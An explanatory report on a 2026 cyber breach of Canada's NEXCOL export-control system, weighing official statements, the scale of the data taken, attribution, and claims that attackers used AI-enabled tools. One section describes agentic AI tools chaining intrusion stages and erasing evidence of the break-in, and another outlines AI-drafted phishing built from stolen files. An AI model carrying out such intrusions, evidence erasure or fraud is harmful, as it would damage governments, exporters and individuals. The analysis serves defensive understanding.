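On the morning of 1 December, the technology news site BetaKit published Riehl's article under a headline about an AI-assisted attack that "appears to have breached" the export system. This wording presented the breach as uncertain, although it was the one thing Anand had stated without hedging. It was still unclear who had caused the breach and with what tools. BetaKit had asked Anand's office for more details about what was affected.

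The same day, Carney told reporters on Parliament Hill that there had been "some data compromise", and Anand then gave the number of documents and people affected. Caruso-Moro and Niari's story included her figures by 6:33 p.m., less than 22 hours after the first statement. Reports published in that interval, including the one in The Hacker News, reliably show what officials had said by then, but they are not evidence that no data was stolen.

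## What was taken and which federal systems were reached

When the government disclosed the breach on 30 November, it did not say whether the intruders had taken anything. The next day, Prime Minister Carney confirmed "some data compromise" but gave no specifics, according to Global News' *Carney says some Canadian data has been ‘compromised’ in AI cyberattacks*. David McGuinty, who as defence minister is also responsible for CSE, said that attackers had stolen data from government networks, according to the Associated Press report in 95.5 WSB's *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). By early that evening, Anand had given the first figures on the scale of the breach.

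McGuinty also said that several websites had temporarily shut down, including one for military recruitment. He did not say whether the attackers had taken recruitment data.

On 2 December McGuinty, the minister who had announced the theft, took more questions at InCyber, a cybersecurity forum in Ottawa. He confirmed that the attackers had taken information from the foreign ministry but said he did not know what kind, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Canadá asegura que ciberataque contra sus sistemas gubernamentales fue "contenido"* (2026), a Spanish-language report first published in the newspaper Listín Diario.

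McGuinty also said that, as far as he understood, the attack was contained. But he had no new details on the scale of the damage, and CSE was still installing patches, according to the Canadian Press report in CP24's *'We are not doomed'* (2026). On 30 November, Anand had said only that officials had taken steps to contain the incident.

### Anand's figures

Anand posted a signed update on X shortly after 7 p.m. Ottawa time on 1 December, according to Palliser Post's *Anand* (2026). She wrote that officials had identified "approximately 4,600 individuals or organizations that have been affected" by the NEXCOL breach, along with approximately 125,000 documents from the system. An Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB and time-stamped 5:46 p.m. includes these figures, so reporters had them before she posted.

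Some reports date the update a day later. Prokerala's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes the same sentences but gives the date as Wednesday 2 December, local time. The first release was certainly on Tuesday, because Canadian and American outlets published the figures that evening and Anand referred to Wednesday's NATO meeting as still to come. It was already Wednesday morning in India when she posted, which may explain the later date. The department may also have reissued the text the next day.

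Both figures are rounded and provisional. Anand said the count of people and organizations was what was known "at this point" and promised more information as it became available, according to Caruso-Moro and Niari. Their headline says "more than 125,000 files", which her update does not support, because she said "approximately". *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada* (Trinh, 2026) repeated both figures unchanged on 5 December.

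### Affected, stolen, accessed or compromised

Officials used different words for what happened to the data, and reporters often replaced one with another. In the table, words in quotation marks are direct quotes, and the rest appear only in reporters' paraphrases.

| Speaker | Date | Word | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | 1 December | "compromise" | Some data, with no system named |
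| McGuinty | 1 December | stolen (paraphrase) | Data on government networks |
| Anand | 1 December | "affected" | 4,600 people and organizations, 125,000 documents |
| McGuinty | 2 December | taken (paraphrase, in Spanish) | Foreign ministry information |
| Cyber Centre | 3 December | "serious breach" | Export control data |
| Global Affairs Canada | 5 December | stolen, accessed (paraphrase) | The 4,600 parties' data, the 125,000 documents |

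Someone who opens a file on a server has accessed it, and someone who copies it to another computer has stolen it, even though the original is still there. "Compromised" covers both, because the owner can no longer count on the file being confidential. "Affected" is the loosest of the four terms, since it could also describe a file that the intruders altered or deleted, or one that they could have opened but perhaps did not.

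Anand may have chosen the vague word because officials did not yet know more. A server's logs may show that an intruder entered a folder but not which files the intruder took. In that case, officials counting honestly would include every file in the folder.

The ministers' statements establish that attackers stole some data from the foreign ministry and that the breach affected about 125,000 documents, but not that all 125,000 were stolen. The summary above SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) combined the two claims, reporting that McGuinty said the stolen data included 125,000 documents. The same Associated Press story, as carried by 95.5 WSB, attributes the statement about the theft to McGuinty and the number to Anand.

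The best evidence for the stronger reading is Trinh's report for CTV News, in which Trinh wrote that Global Affairs Canada estimated 4,600 people or businesses had data stolen. If that reflects the department's own wording, all 4,600 had data taken. But Trinh was paraphrasing, and also describes the documents as "accessed", not stolen.

### What the numbers allow

The average is about 27 documents per affected party, but the losses could be very uneven. If 100 large exporters had 1,000 affected documents each, they would account for 100,000 of the total. The other 4,500 parties would share the remaining 25,000, or between five and six each.

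It is also unclear whom the department counted. The invented Northlake file described earlier names six parties: the Canadian manufacturer, its export manager, the Polish distributor, the distributor's director, the Polish defence ministry and the American firm behind the detector. That file would add one to the total if the department counted only applicants, or six if it counted everyone named in a document. Wilson (2026), in *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files*, describes the records as "naming" about 4,600 people and organizations, which assumes the broader count, but Anand's own word, "affected", is consistent with either.

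Two details support the narrower count. On 30 November Anand had directed officials to contact "the impacted users", a phrase that suggests people with NEXCOL accounts. By the evening of 1 December the department had contacted everyone on its list. Staff could have done that quickly using applicants' e-mail addresses, but a broader count might have required them to search thousands of attachments for names and then write to foreign companies and ministries. Neither detail is conclusive, because the application form also records the consignee's e-mail address.

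If the 4,600 were all applicants, the files probably cover more than one year. The department received 5,724 applications in 2025, an average of only 1.2 each for 4,600 applicants. Many defence exporters would file more than that because they often need a permit for each customer.

The number of documents is an even poorer guide to how many applications the breach involved. Anand did not define "document", which could mean an attachment, a completed form, an issued permit or a quarterly shipment report. The table shows how many applications would produce 125,000 documents, assuming the intruders reached complete files. The last column divides the result by the 5,660 applications the department processed in 2025.

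| Documents per application | Applications involved | Years of work at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62,500 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 2.2 |
| 22 | about 5,700 | 1.0 |

The first row is unlikely because two attachments is the minimum the department's handbook requires, and most files would also contain a form and often a contract or invoice. The other rows are all plausible. At five documents per application, the number of applications would be slightly more than the total processed from 2021 to 2025, and at 22 it would cover a single year. The intruders may have reached only part of each file, such as a folder of end-use statements, in which case the number of applications could be much higher.

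Anand also did not say how many of the documents concern military goods. Military items made up about 61 per cent of applications in 2025, and the same share of the 125,000 documents would be roughly 76,000. This estimate is rough because applications for military goods may have more attachments than others, the intruders may have picked out certain files, and the annual total may leave out applications for other goods that NEXCOL handles, such as timber logs.

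It is also unclear whether the intruders reached technical drawings. If they reached complete files for military goods, they very likely reached some drawings, because applicants can include them in the required technical description. But officials have not listed the types of document involved. According to Wilson, a source told CBC News that the documents hold military and commercial information, but "military information" could mean anything from the name of a part to its full design.

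Company executives have also described the data, though mostly from their knowledge of the system. Al Vigier, head of the AI automation company Caseway, told Trinh that NEXCOL records what a company exports, who buys it and where it goes. Caseway had received no notification, so Vigier was describing what NEXCOL contains, not what the intruders took.

An unnamed robotics executive told Trinh that the breach might have exposed information about American clients, noting that more than half of Canada's defence exports go to the United States. But most of those exports need no permit, so the affected files are more likely to name American suppliers than American customers.

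### The recruitment portal

When Wilson reported on 2 December, people could not use the recruitment portal, where applications to join the Canadian Armed Forces start. A message on the site promised to restore services "as quickly as possible". The outage came while the military was trying to recruit as many people as it could after years of personnel shortages.

Official accounts of the portal became more reassuring over three days. On 1 December McGuinty confirmed the shutdown but did not say whether the attackers had taken recruitment data. On 2 December he said that "aucun document important" (no important document) had been lost, according to *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral* (Bronskill, 2026), a Canadian Press report in French. On 3 December the Cyber Centre said in a media statement, reported by The Canadian Press, that no data was lost after officials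 took the portal offline.

The word "important" leaves open the possibility that something less important was lost. The word may come from a translation of a remark McGuinty made in English. But the Dominican Republic Post also reported that the Defence Department had lost no information of importance, so McGuinty probably did qualify his assurance.

The Cyber Centre said the portal lost no data, while McGuinty said only that it lost no important documents. The Cyber Centre's account is the better evidence because it came a day later, in a prepared statement from the agency that defends federal networks, whereas McGuinty was answering reporters' questions. The two accounts are compatible, and McGuinty may have been speaking cautiously before technical staff had finished their checks.

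It is less clear whether anyone broke into the portal. Wilson writes that the breach "also reached" the Department of National Defence and that McGuinty confirmed the attack had hit the recruitment site. The Cyber Centre later gave a milder account, saying officials took the portal offline as a precaution because of suspicious online activity. That could mean a burst of strange requests, repeated failed logins, or a successful unauthorized login, and only the last is an intrusion. The Cyber Centre's assurance about data does not show which occurred.

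The Defence Department told CBC News that it had also taken down a second web page as a precaution on 25 November after spotting suspicious activity, according to Wilson. Global Affairs Canada learned of the NEXCOL breach the same day. The same alert may have prompted both departments to act, but officials have not connected the two events or identified the page.

### The status of each system

NEXCOL is the only federal system that officials have confirmed as breached. For the others, they have reported suspicious activity, a shutdown or both.

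| System | What officials reported | Data taken? | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXCOL | A breach, discovered on 25 November | Yes, but officials have not said how much the intruders copied | Back online since 28 November |
| Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal | Suspicious online activity | No, according to the Cyber Centre | Offline as a precaution, and still unavailable in reports of 2 December |
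| Another Defence Department web page | Suspicious activity | No loss reported | Offline from 25 November, with no return date given |
| Other websites, not named | Temporary shutdowns | No loss reported | Unknown |
| Other federal networks | Unauthorized activity over several weeks | No, according to the Cyber Centre | Unknown |

The fourth row is based on McGuinty's phrase "several websites". He did not list the sites in the published reports, so it is unclear how many had been approached by attackers and how many were down only for patching.

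Officials have not said that the November intruders reached the Canada Revenue Agency or the immigration authorities, though news coverage made the list of victims look longer than it was. Brent Arnold, a cybersecurity and privacy lawyer, told CBC News that an attack on either body could expose social insurance numbers and passport details, but Wilson makes clear that Arnold was talking about a future attack.

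Trinh calls NEXCOL the attack's "primary target", but officials have identified it only as the system where the intruders reached data. The intruders may have wanted export files from the start, or they may have tried many government systems and found this one easiest to enter.

### How far the Cyber Centre's assurance goes

In a 3 December statement that also addressed the recruitment portal, the Cyber Centre said no information had been compromised in any incident other than the breach of export control data, according to The Canadian Press. Three days earlier, the Office of the Chief Information Officer had disclosed several weeks of unauthorized activity within the government's networks.

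Both statements can be true, because unauthorized activity inside a network does not always compromise confidential information. An attacker might log in to a server that holds only public web pages, or defenders might block a malicious program before it reaches a database. NEXCOL is a federal system, so some of the activity detected over those weeks may have been part of the same breach.

Palliser Post wrote that attackers "had been inside its networks for weeks", but the earlier statement could describe one long intrusion or a series of short ones.

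However, the way the NEXCOL breach was discovered is a reason to treat the Cyber Centre's assurance with caution. Officials found the breach only after they had detected the wider activity. If the first alert came in early November and the intruders were already in the permit system, officials took about three weeks to find them there. A second breach could take just as long to find, and the Cyber Centre gave its assurance only three days after the government said its investigation was still under way.

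Investigators also find it easier to prove a theft than to rule one out. A record of a large download is strong evidence that data left a system, but the lack of one is reassuring only if the system logged downloads, kept the logs long enough and prevented the intruder from altering them. The published accounts of the statement leave out which systems the Cyber Centre checked and how far back its records went.

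Still, the agency is better placed to judge than anyone else who has spoken publicly. Of the federal incidents it handled in the year to March 2026, it detected about 72 per cent before the institutions reported them. Its assurance deserves considerable weight for the incidents it had identified by 3 December, but much less for any it had not yet found.

The assurance also covers information but not access. An intruder can leave a hidden way to return to a system before compromising any documents. Trinh reports that the government's patches were meant to stop the intruder from advancing further into the network, which implies that the intruder had already moved beyond the point of entry. Officials have not described any such movement, and McGuinty said the attack was contained without saying where it had spread.

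## Who was responsible and what part AI played

The Canadian government has not said who the intruders were. On 30 November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that the activity on federal networks "appears" to come from malicious actors using "AI-enabled tools". Anand's statement that evening was almost identical on this point. Neither statement gave supporting evidence.

Proof that the intruders used AI would do little to identify them, because a foreign intelligence service and a student can download the same attack software. Investigators could also identify the intruders without learning how much of the work AI did.

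### What "AI-enabled tools" could mean

The phrase can mean anything from a program that speeds up the search for weak points to one that carries out most of a break-in under human direction.

| What the AI does | What people do | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with one step, such as writing a deceptive email or searching code for a flaw | Everything else | Little on the victim's side, but perhaps records at the company that runs the AI model |
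| Scans many systems and tries known flaws | Choose the targets and take over once the tool gets in | Traffic from a server known to run such a tool, followed by slower manual commands |
| Links several stages, from finding a flaw to copying files | Choose the target, set the goal and supervise | Rapid changes of approach at every stage, or instructions to the AI left on the attackers' server |
| Runs the whole operation, including the choice of target | Nothing after the launch | Complete records of the operation that contain no human decisions |

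The government's wording fits any of the first three rows. The fourth is unlikely, because the Cyber Centre judged in its November advisory that people still choose the targets and oversee the operation.

How quickly an attacker adapts is a better test for AI than how quickly it sends requests, since ordinary scripts have long been able to send thousands a minute. When a server returns an unexpected error message, an ordinary script repeats its request or moves to the next one on its list. A person might need ten minutes to read the message and write a better request, while an AI agent could do so in seconds and continue all night. A log full of quick, well-aimed corrections would therefore be good evidence of AI, although a skilled person with well-prepared scripts might leave a similar record for a short time.

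Investigators can learn more if they obtain the attackers' server, which may still hold the instructions they gave the AI. A company that sells access to a model may also find the operation in its customer records, but attackers who run a freely available model on their own computers leave no such records. According to the advisory from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, agentic AI can also erase evidence of an intrusion as part of the same automated sequence it uses to break in.

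### The case for the government's claim

The officials who made the claim can see the evidence, because CSE has access to the logs of federal networks. McGuinty said the agency was investigating with Canadian and foreign partners, according to the Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB. CSE had also been tracking servers that ran ARTEX, the most common of the AI attack tools in its advisory, and its staff could compare the addresses of those servers with those in federal logs. A match would be strong evidence that the intruders had such a tool, but it would not show how much the tool did. Officials have not said whether they found a match.

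The claim also fits what other governments were reporting. On 19 November the European Commission confirmed what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". According to Markovic, the European Union's cybersecurity service detected ARTEX in that campaign. The following week Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous AI-driven attacks on organizations in critical infrastructure sectors. On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in other countries published guidance on defending against tools like ARTEX. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reported that the guidance came out alongside alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and that all of them described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

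These reports make it more likely that the intruders in Canada used AI. But if attackers used it in six of every ten intrusions that month, a victim could blame AI without checking and be right that often.

The "similar incidents" that the Canadian government mentioned may also be unrelated, even if they happened close together. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported attacks on systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the office that coordinates American intelligence, but officials did not describe them as part of a wider attack.

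### Reasons for caution

"Appears" is a sensible word early in an investigation. Officials may have become more certain since, but they have not published a firmer assessment. On 3 December The Canadian Press still wrote of an "apparent" attack and of intrusions that "seemed" to involve AI-assisted tools. Two days later Trinh described, without qualification, a cyberattack "enabled by artificial intelligence". This firmer wording does not show that there was new evidence.

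Blaming AI can also suit a victim, because a breach sounds less avoidable if the attackers had a powerful new tool than if staff had left a known flaw unpatched. Officials have not disclosed how the intruders entered NEXCOL, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The Treasury Board did acknowledge in its statement that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities in AI-assisted attacks are well known, which officials would have had little reason to include if they only wanted an excuse.

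Political leaders had their own reasons to emphasize AI. On 1 December, Carney called for international cooperation on the threat and backed Britain's plan to prioritize AI safeguards when it leads the Group of 20 in 2027. The attack strengthened the case for a policy he already favoured, which is a reason to ask for evidence of AI's role but not to assume the claim is false.

No named security researcher appears to have publicly supported or disputed the claim about Canada. Researchers had little to examine, because neither statement of 30 November included log extracts, samples of the attackers' software or server addresses.

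The intruders on federal networks probably used AI in some way. CSE was able to check this, and AI tools were common by November. The evidence that they used AI against NEXCOL is weaker, since Anand tied the tools only to the wider activity. No public evidence shows how much difference AI made.

### The attack on Britain's welfare department

The closest comparison is an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution on 26 November, the day after Canadian officials found the NEXCOL breach. By 28 November it had confirmed a deliberate cyberattack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

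Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the attack on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that questions the prime minister. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) recorded several versions of the British claim, some stronger than others. The last row gives the Canadian wording for comparison.

| Speaker | Claim about AI | Reason given |
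|---|---|---|
| Burnham, at first | The activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools | Its "speed and nature" |
| Burnham, later in the same answer | "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" | None |
| Downing Street, the same day | The attack appeared to involve AI tools | Its speed and nature |
| Pat McFadden, work and pensions secretary | The department believed that AI tools had enabled a deliberate, malicious attack | None reported |
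| Canada's Office of the Chief Information Officer | The activity "appears" to come from actors using AI-enabled tools | None |

Burnham went from an inference to a confirmation within one answer, without adding any evidence. He may only have been restating his first sentence more bluntly, and Downing Street's statement was more cautious. He did not describe the attack or explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government did not name a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

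Burnham also told MPs that "we're at the tipping point", citing a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people can control it (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). That is a forecast about AI in general and is not evidence about this attack.

Britain at least gave a reason, though a vague one. Burnham referred to activity that officials observed "when the attack became apparent". If staff were blocking the intruders at the time, they could have seen how quickly the intruders changed tactics, which is a better sign of AI than a high number of requests. Canadian officials had several weeks of activity to study but have not said what in it pointed to AI.

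Canada confirmed a theft, while Burnham said there was no evidence so far that the attackers had taken personal data, although some affected systems held it. NEXCOL was back three days after officials found the breach, but the British services were still offline on 1 December, five days after the shutdown. Pension and benefit payments continued throughout. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

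The British case therefore only modestly supports the Canadian claim. The two allied governments reached the same conclusion about AI in the same week, but neither published enough for outsiders to check it.

On 24 November, two days before the department shut down its services, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the counterpart of Canada's Cyber Centre, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

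If the intrusion in Canada followed this pattern, AI would help explain how quickly the intruders worked or how many systems they could try. They would still have needed an ordinary way in, such as an unpatched server or a stolen password.

### What ministers said about the culprits

On 2 December McGuinty told reporters at the InCyber forum that he was "not in a position to offer any insight" into where the attacks came from or why they happened, according to Trinh. He said such an attack can come from criminals, states or hackers, depending on its nature. Bronskill took this to mean that any of the three could be responsible in this case. McGuinty also warned that CSE might never publicly name the attackers because of "limitations in terms of what they can say".

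The next day a reporter asked Carney whether the government would reveal who was behind the attack. He said it was possible to "narrow the field of state and non-state actors". This was more optimistic than McGuinty's answer, but the two are compatible. Investigators might, for example, rule out most criminal groups and still be unable to tell which of two foreign governments was responsible. They might also know who did it and be keeping it secret.

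### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators usually begin with the computers, accounts and software the attackers used. They check whether the same addresses, code or working habits appeared in earlier attacks by a known group. They then try to find out who the group works for, which may take intercepted messages, informants or help from an allied agency. Each step tends to be less certain than the one before.

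For example, an IP address in a victim's log might lead to a rented server in the Netherlands. Records from an earlier attack might show that a known group had rented the same server in the spring. Investigators would still have to establish whether the group was using the server in November, and whether the group was working for a government, a customer or itself. The server's location would be almost worthless as evidence, because attackers can rent or hijack computers in any country.

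Analysts also consider motive, timing and method. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that experts saw signs of Kremlin-backed hackers in an attack on the British carmaker. They pointed to new ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment), the strategic timing and the attackers' efforts to hide their identity. Criminals also write new software and hide their identity, so each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. Together they may justify suspicion, but a government would normally want more evidence before making an accusation.

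AI makes some of the traditional signs of who was responsible less reliable. Advanced skill used to suggest that a state was involved. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) covers a report in which the AI company Anthropic found that AI had removed much of states' advantage in skill. The report described both a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

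Shared tools cause a similar problem. Markovic reports that Microsoft has linked ARTEX, for example, to North Korean as well as Chinese hackers.

The choice of NEXCOL is also ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service could use export files to study Canada's defence industry, a rival manufacturer could look up prices, and a criminal could use the names and contract details for fraud. The thieves' next actions may reveal more. A ransom demand or an offer to sell the files would point towards criminals, though a state could stage either one. Officials have not mentioned a ransom demand, but that is at most slight evidence of espionage, since an extortionist may wait weeks before making contact.

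### The suspicion of Russia

The unnamed robotics executive whom Trinh interviewed believes that Russia was involved and that Canada's support for Ukraine may have made it a target. The executive is not part of the investigation, and Trinh's article gives no technical evidence for this view.

A Russian motive is plausible. According to Canada's official threat forecast, the country was "very likely" a valuable target for Russian espionage because of its NATO membership, its support for Ukraine and its presence in the Arctic, Burnaby Now reported. But motive alone does not distinguish Russia from other suspects. According to the same forecast, Indian state-sponsored hackers were likely spying on federal networks, The Record reported. The Cyber Centre considers China the greatest continuing espionage threat to Canada.

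### Why governments withhold a name

McGuinty did not explain the limits on what CSE can say. The most common reason for secrecy is to protect the source of the information. If CSE had identified the intruders by reading their messages, an announcement might prompt them to change how they communicate. Investigators may also want to keep watching a server whose users do not know it has been found.

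A public accusation also carries diplomatic risks. The accused state may deny it, demand proof or retaliate, and a mistake would make later accusations less credible. Naming a state also puts pressure on the accuser to act. A government may therefore wait until it is more certain, or until allies are ready to join the accusation.

Canada does sometimes name the states it considers responsible for cyber activity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement on People's Republic of China reconnaissance of Canadian systems* attributed months of scanning against many Canadian domains to a sophisticated Chinese state-sponsored actor. Scanning, or probing systems for weak points, is less serious than theft, and the Cyber Centre used the announcement to urge organizations to be vigilant. In June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) also referred to attributions it had made over the previous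 year, in a statement meant to raise awareness of threats from foreign states and their affiliates.

In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting the United Kingdom* (2025), Anand, McGuinty and the public safety minister joined allies in condemning Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. They connected its cyber activity to the bombing of the Mariupol theatre in Ukraine more than three years earlier. By that standard, silence a week after the NEXCOL disclosure is normal and does not indicate whether CSE has a suspect.

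### Retaliation and the NATO meeting

At his news conference on 3 December, Carney said the cyber threat had "changed quite dramatically over the last six months". He added that Canada had offensive as well as defensive capabilities and that "if appropriate, we would use those offensive capabilities", according to The Canadian Press. He did not say that Canada had retaliated or decided to do so.

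Canada could act against the attackers' computers without naming anyone. CSE had already disrupted computers behind a phishing campaign in 2025, and it could try to disable a server that was attacking federal networks before it knew who had rented it. This was risky because the server might belong to an innocent company that the attackers had also hacked. Disabling it would also not recover files that they had copied elsewhere. The government would have to decide which state was responsible before it imposed sanctions or expelled diplomats.

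Anand said on 1 December that she planned to raise the idea of a joint response to cyber and hybrid threats at a meeting of NATO foreign ministers the next day, according to 95.5 WSB. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation, so the topic was much broader than NEXCOL. Allies could help by comparing technical traces from attacks on their own systems, which might show whether the "similar incidents" had a common tool or culprit. They could also make a joint accusation, as they did against the GRU. It is unclear what the ministers agreed, or whether they discussed the Canadian breach in any detail.

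## Consequences for exporters and the duty to notify them

Exporters could use NEXCOL again from 28 November, but restoring it did not recover the files the intruders had copied. Thieves could use those files for fraud or commercial espionage, and a foreign intelligence service could combine them to study Canada's defence industry.

Two chief executives described these risks to CTV News in interviews that Trinh reported on 5 December. One was Al Vigier of Caseway, which has government and military contracts. The other was the robotics executive, whose identity CTV News withheld to allow a frank interview. Neither reported that anyone had misused a stolen file, so their remarks are evidence only of what the industry fears.

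### Fraudulent messages

Vigier told Trinh that affected companies should expect "targeted phishing campaigns" powered by AI. A message could mention the company's application number, customer and product, and Vigier thought the recipient would very probably open it.

For example, in the invented sale of gunsights by Northlake Optics to Wisent Supply, described earlier, a thief might e-mail Northlake's export manager, quoting the application number and the model, NL-40, and warning that the end-use statement had expired. The e-mail would link to a copy of the NEXCOL login page, and once the manager entered the company's access key there, the thief could log in as Northlake.

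A thief could also target the customer by posing as Northlake and sending Wisent's director new bank details for the $2,628,000 order of 40 sights and 8 spare detectors. The thief would have the payment dates and a signature to copy from the stolen contract.

AI would matter here mainly because it saves labour. A fraudster who spent 20 minutes per party reading a file and writing an e-mail would need about 1,530 hours, or 38 weeks of full-time work, to contact all 4,600 affected parties. An AI model could probably draft all the messages within a day, in each recipient's language.

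A fraudster could also imitate the government's own breach notices. Anand announced publicly that her department had contacted everyone affected, so a company might not be surprised by a late e-mail inviting it to open a list of its stolen documents. Because a correct application number no longer proves that a message comes from the department, the safest response is to type NEXCOL's address by hand rather than follow a link, and to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number the company already had.

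Private individuals can also apply through NEXCOL for permits to take firearms abroad, and a file that links a name and home address to a gun would be useful to a burglar. Officials have not said whether the affected documents include firearms applications.

### Commercial espionage

Vigier said that for a defence company, the information in NEXCOL is "essentially your entire product line and customer list". That is nearly true for a firm that sells controlled goods mainly to Europe or the Middle East, but exaggerated for one that sells mostly to the Canadian military or American customers, because most of those sales need no export permit.

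The robotics executive was more concerned about the investment behind the sales. According to Trinh, the executive said companies spend heavily to develop their own supply chains, negotiate commercial relationships and gain an advantage over competitors, and that the disclosure could undermine years of this work.

A stolen price can harm an exporter quickly, though other information stays useful to a rival for longer. If a rival learned that Northlake charges $62,000 for each sight, it could offer a similar one for $60,000 in the next competition and win without cutting its price more than necessary, and Northlake might never learn why it lost.

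| Information in a file | Possible use | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Application number and contact names | Fraudulent messages | Until staff change or recipients become suspicious |
| Price and payment terms | Underbidding, or demanding the same discount | Until the next price change |
| Delivery date and depot | Following or disrupting a shipment | Until the goods arrive |
| Private comments about a customer | Embarrassing the exporter | As long as the relationship lasts |
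| Drawings and performance data | Copying the product or finding ways to defeat it | Possibly decades |

The last row matters most to a country whose forces might face the equipment. An army that knew the detection range of Northlake's sights, for example, could keep its vehicles just beyond that range. Northlake can change a price quickly, but its customer can't easily replace sights already fitted to 40 vehicles.

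NEXCOL's users range from firms with thousands of employees to small start-ups. A start-up probably has more to lose if a single file is exposed, because the technical description in its only application could cover everything it makes, while a large manufacturer might sell hundreds of products.

It is still unclear how many files hold such material. *Canada confirms cyberattack compromised 125,000 government documents* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that the source who described the files to CBC News as military and commercial was familiar with the investigation, so the description deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

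### A combined picture of the industry

The robotics executive's most serious warning to Trinh was that a capable spy agency could piece the files together and learn a good deal about what Canadian defence companies are developing, including products they have not yet made public.

The files could plausibly reveal more together than separately, because each names suppliers, customers and dates that also appear in others. Suppose twelve Canadian manufacturers apply separately to export sights, drones and cameras, and every application lists a detector from the same American factory. The manufacturers may not know about one another, but someone with all the files would know that a delay or sabotage at that factory could stop production of all twelve products.

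Files from different exporters could also reveal a customer's plans. Northlake's application shows that a Polish brigade is fitting new sights before its training starts in April. If two other companies were sending that depot cold-weather batteries and bridging equipment for the same month, an analyst could begin to guess what the brigade was training for.

The claim about undisclosed capabilities is also reasonable. Before a company has announced a new product or found a buyer, it may ask officials for an advisory opinion on whether the product needs a permit. It may also need a permit to send a design to a foreign partner during development. In both cases the government could receive technical details long before the public hears of the product.

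But the picture would have large gaps. Sales to Canada's own forces are not exports, and most sales to the United States are exempt from permits. Trinh notes that the Defence Investment Agency, which buys military equipment for the government, awarded more than $10.5 billion in contracts in the past year. The government also invested in companies that help build fighter jets, Arctic radar and drone defences. These projects would appear in NEXCOL only if a company had applied to send goods or designs abroad, or had asked for an opinion.

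The executive feared that continued attacks could stall Canada's plans for a sovereign defence industry. A single breach disclosed a week ago can't yet confirm that prediction, which concerns investment over several years. More immediately, exporters worried about another theft might leave the sales contract and invoice, which are optional, out of their applications. Officials would then know less about the deal and might have to ask more questions before approving it.

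### American customers and suppliers

Most military exports to the United States are exempt from permits, so an American company could buy Canadian aircraft parts for years without appearing in NEXCOL as a customer. This weakens the robotics executive's warning about American clients.

The exemption also covers some non-military goods. According to Gowling WLG, the newer controls on quantum computers, chipmaking technology and certain metal 3D printers apply to every destination except the United States. A Canadian firm selling a controlled printer would therefore have to name a buyer in Munich on a permit application, but not a buyer in Detroit.

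Some American customers are exposed, chiefly buyers of the ammunition and other munitions that fall outside the exemption. In 2025, exporters used only about a third as many permits for these goods as for military exports to Britain. An American company could also appear as the consignee if it bought goods in Canada for delivery to another country.

American suppliers are at greater risk, because an exporter's technical description may show how an American part works. In the Northlake file, the company at risk is the detector's maker.

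The executive's wider concern about foreign partners is better founded than the point about American clients, because companies selling to Germany, Poland or the Netherlands normally need a permit and must name the recipient and the end user.

### What the law requires of the department

The Privacy Act governs how federal bodies handle information about identifiable people, such as the export manager's name and telephone number, but it does not protect company information such as Northlake's prices.

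For a long time, the Act did not require departments to report a breach, and they followed Treasury Board policy instead. A 2022 directive required a department to notify the Privacy Commissioner and the Treasury Board Secretariat of any "material" privacy breach, meaning one that creates a real risk of significant harm to a person. The department had seven days to do so after determining that the breach was material. The policy also called for departments to notify the people affected.

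If those rules still applied in November 2026, the deadline depended on when Global Affairs Canada judged the breach to be material, a decision that officials have not described. The report would have been due by 2 December if the department made that judgement on 25 November, the day it learned of the breach, or by 7 December if it did so on 30 November. The department might also have concluded that the theft of business telephone numbers did not create a risk of significant harm, though that would be harder to argue for private gun owners.

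Anand did not say in her 30 November statement whether her department had reported the breach to the Commissioner. Global Affairs Canada said that officials were working with "privacy, security, and other specialists", so someone was presumably considering whether to report it. The department reported the January 2024 intrusion to the Commissioner.

When someone requests government records, the Access to Information Act restricts officials from releasing a company's trade secrets and confidential business information, and it generally gives the company a chance to object first. These rules give the company no comparable protection against theft.

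The Office of the Chief Information Officer promised to notify affected companies and individuals alike, but set no deadline. The distinction between the two would matter more in a dispute, because individuals can complain to the Privacy Commissioner if officials failed to protect their personal details, while a company whose prices were stolen would need another remedy, perhaps a lawsuit.

### What the department did

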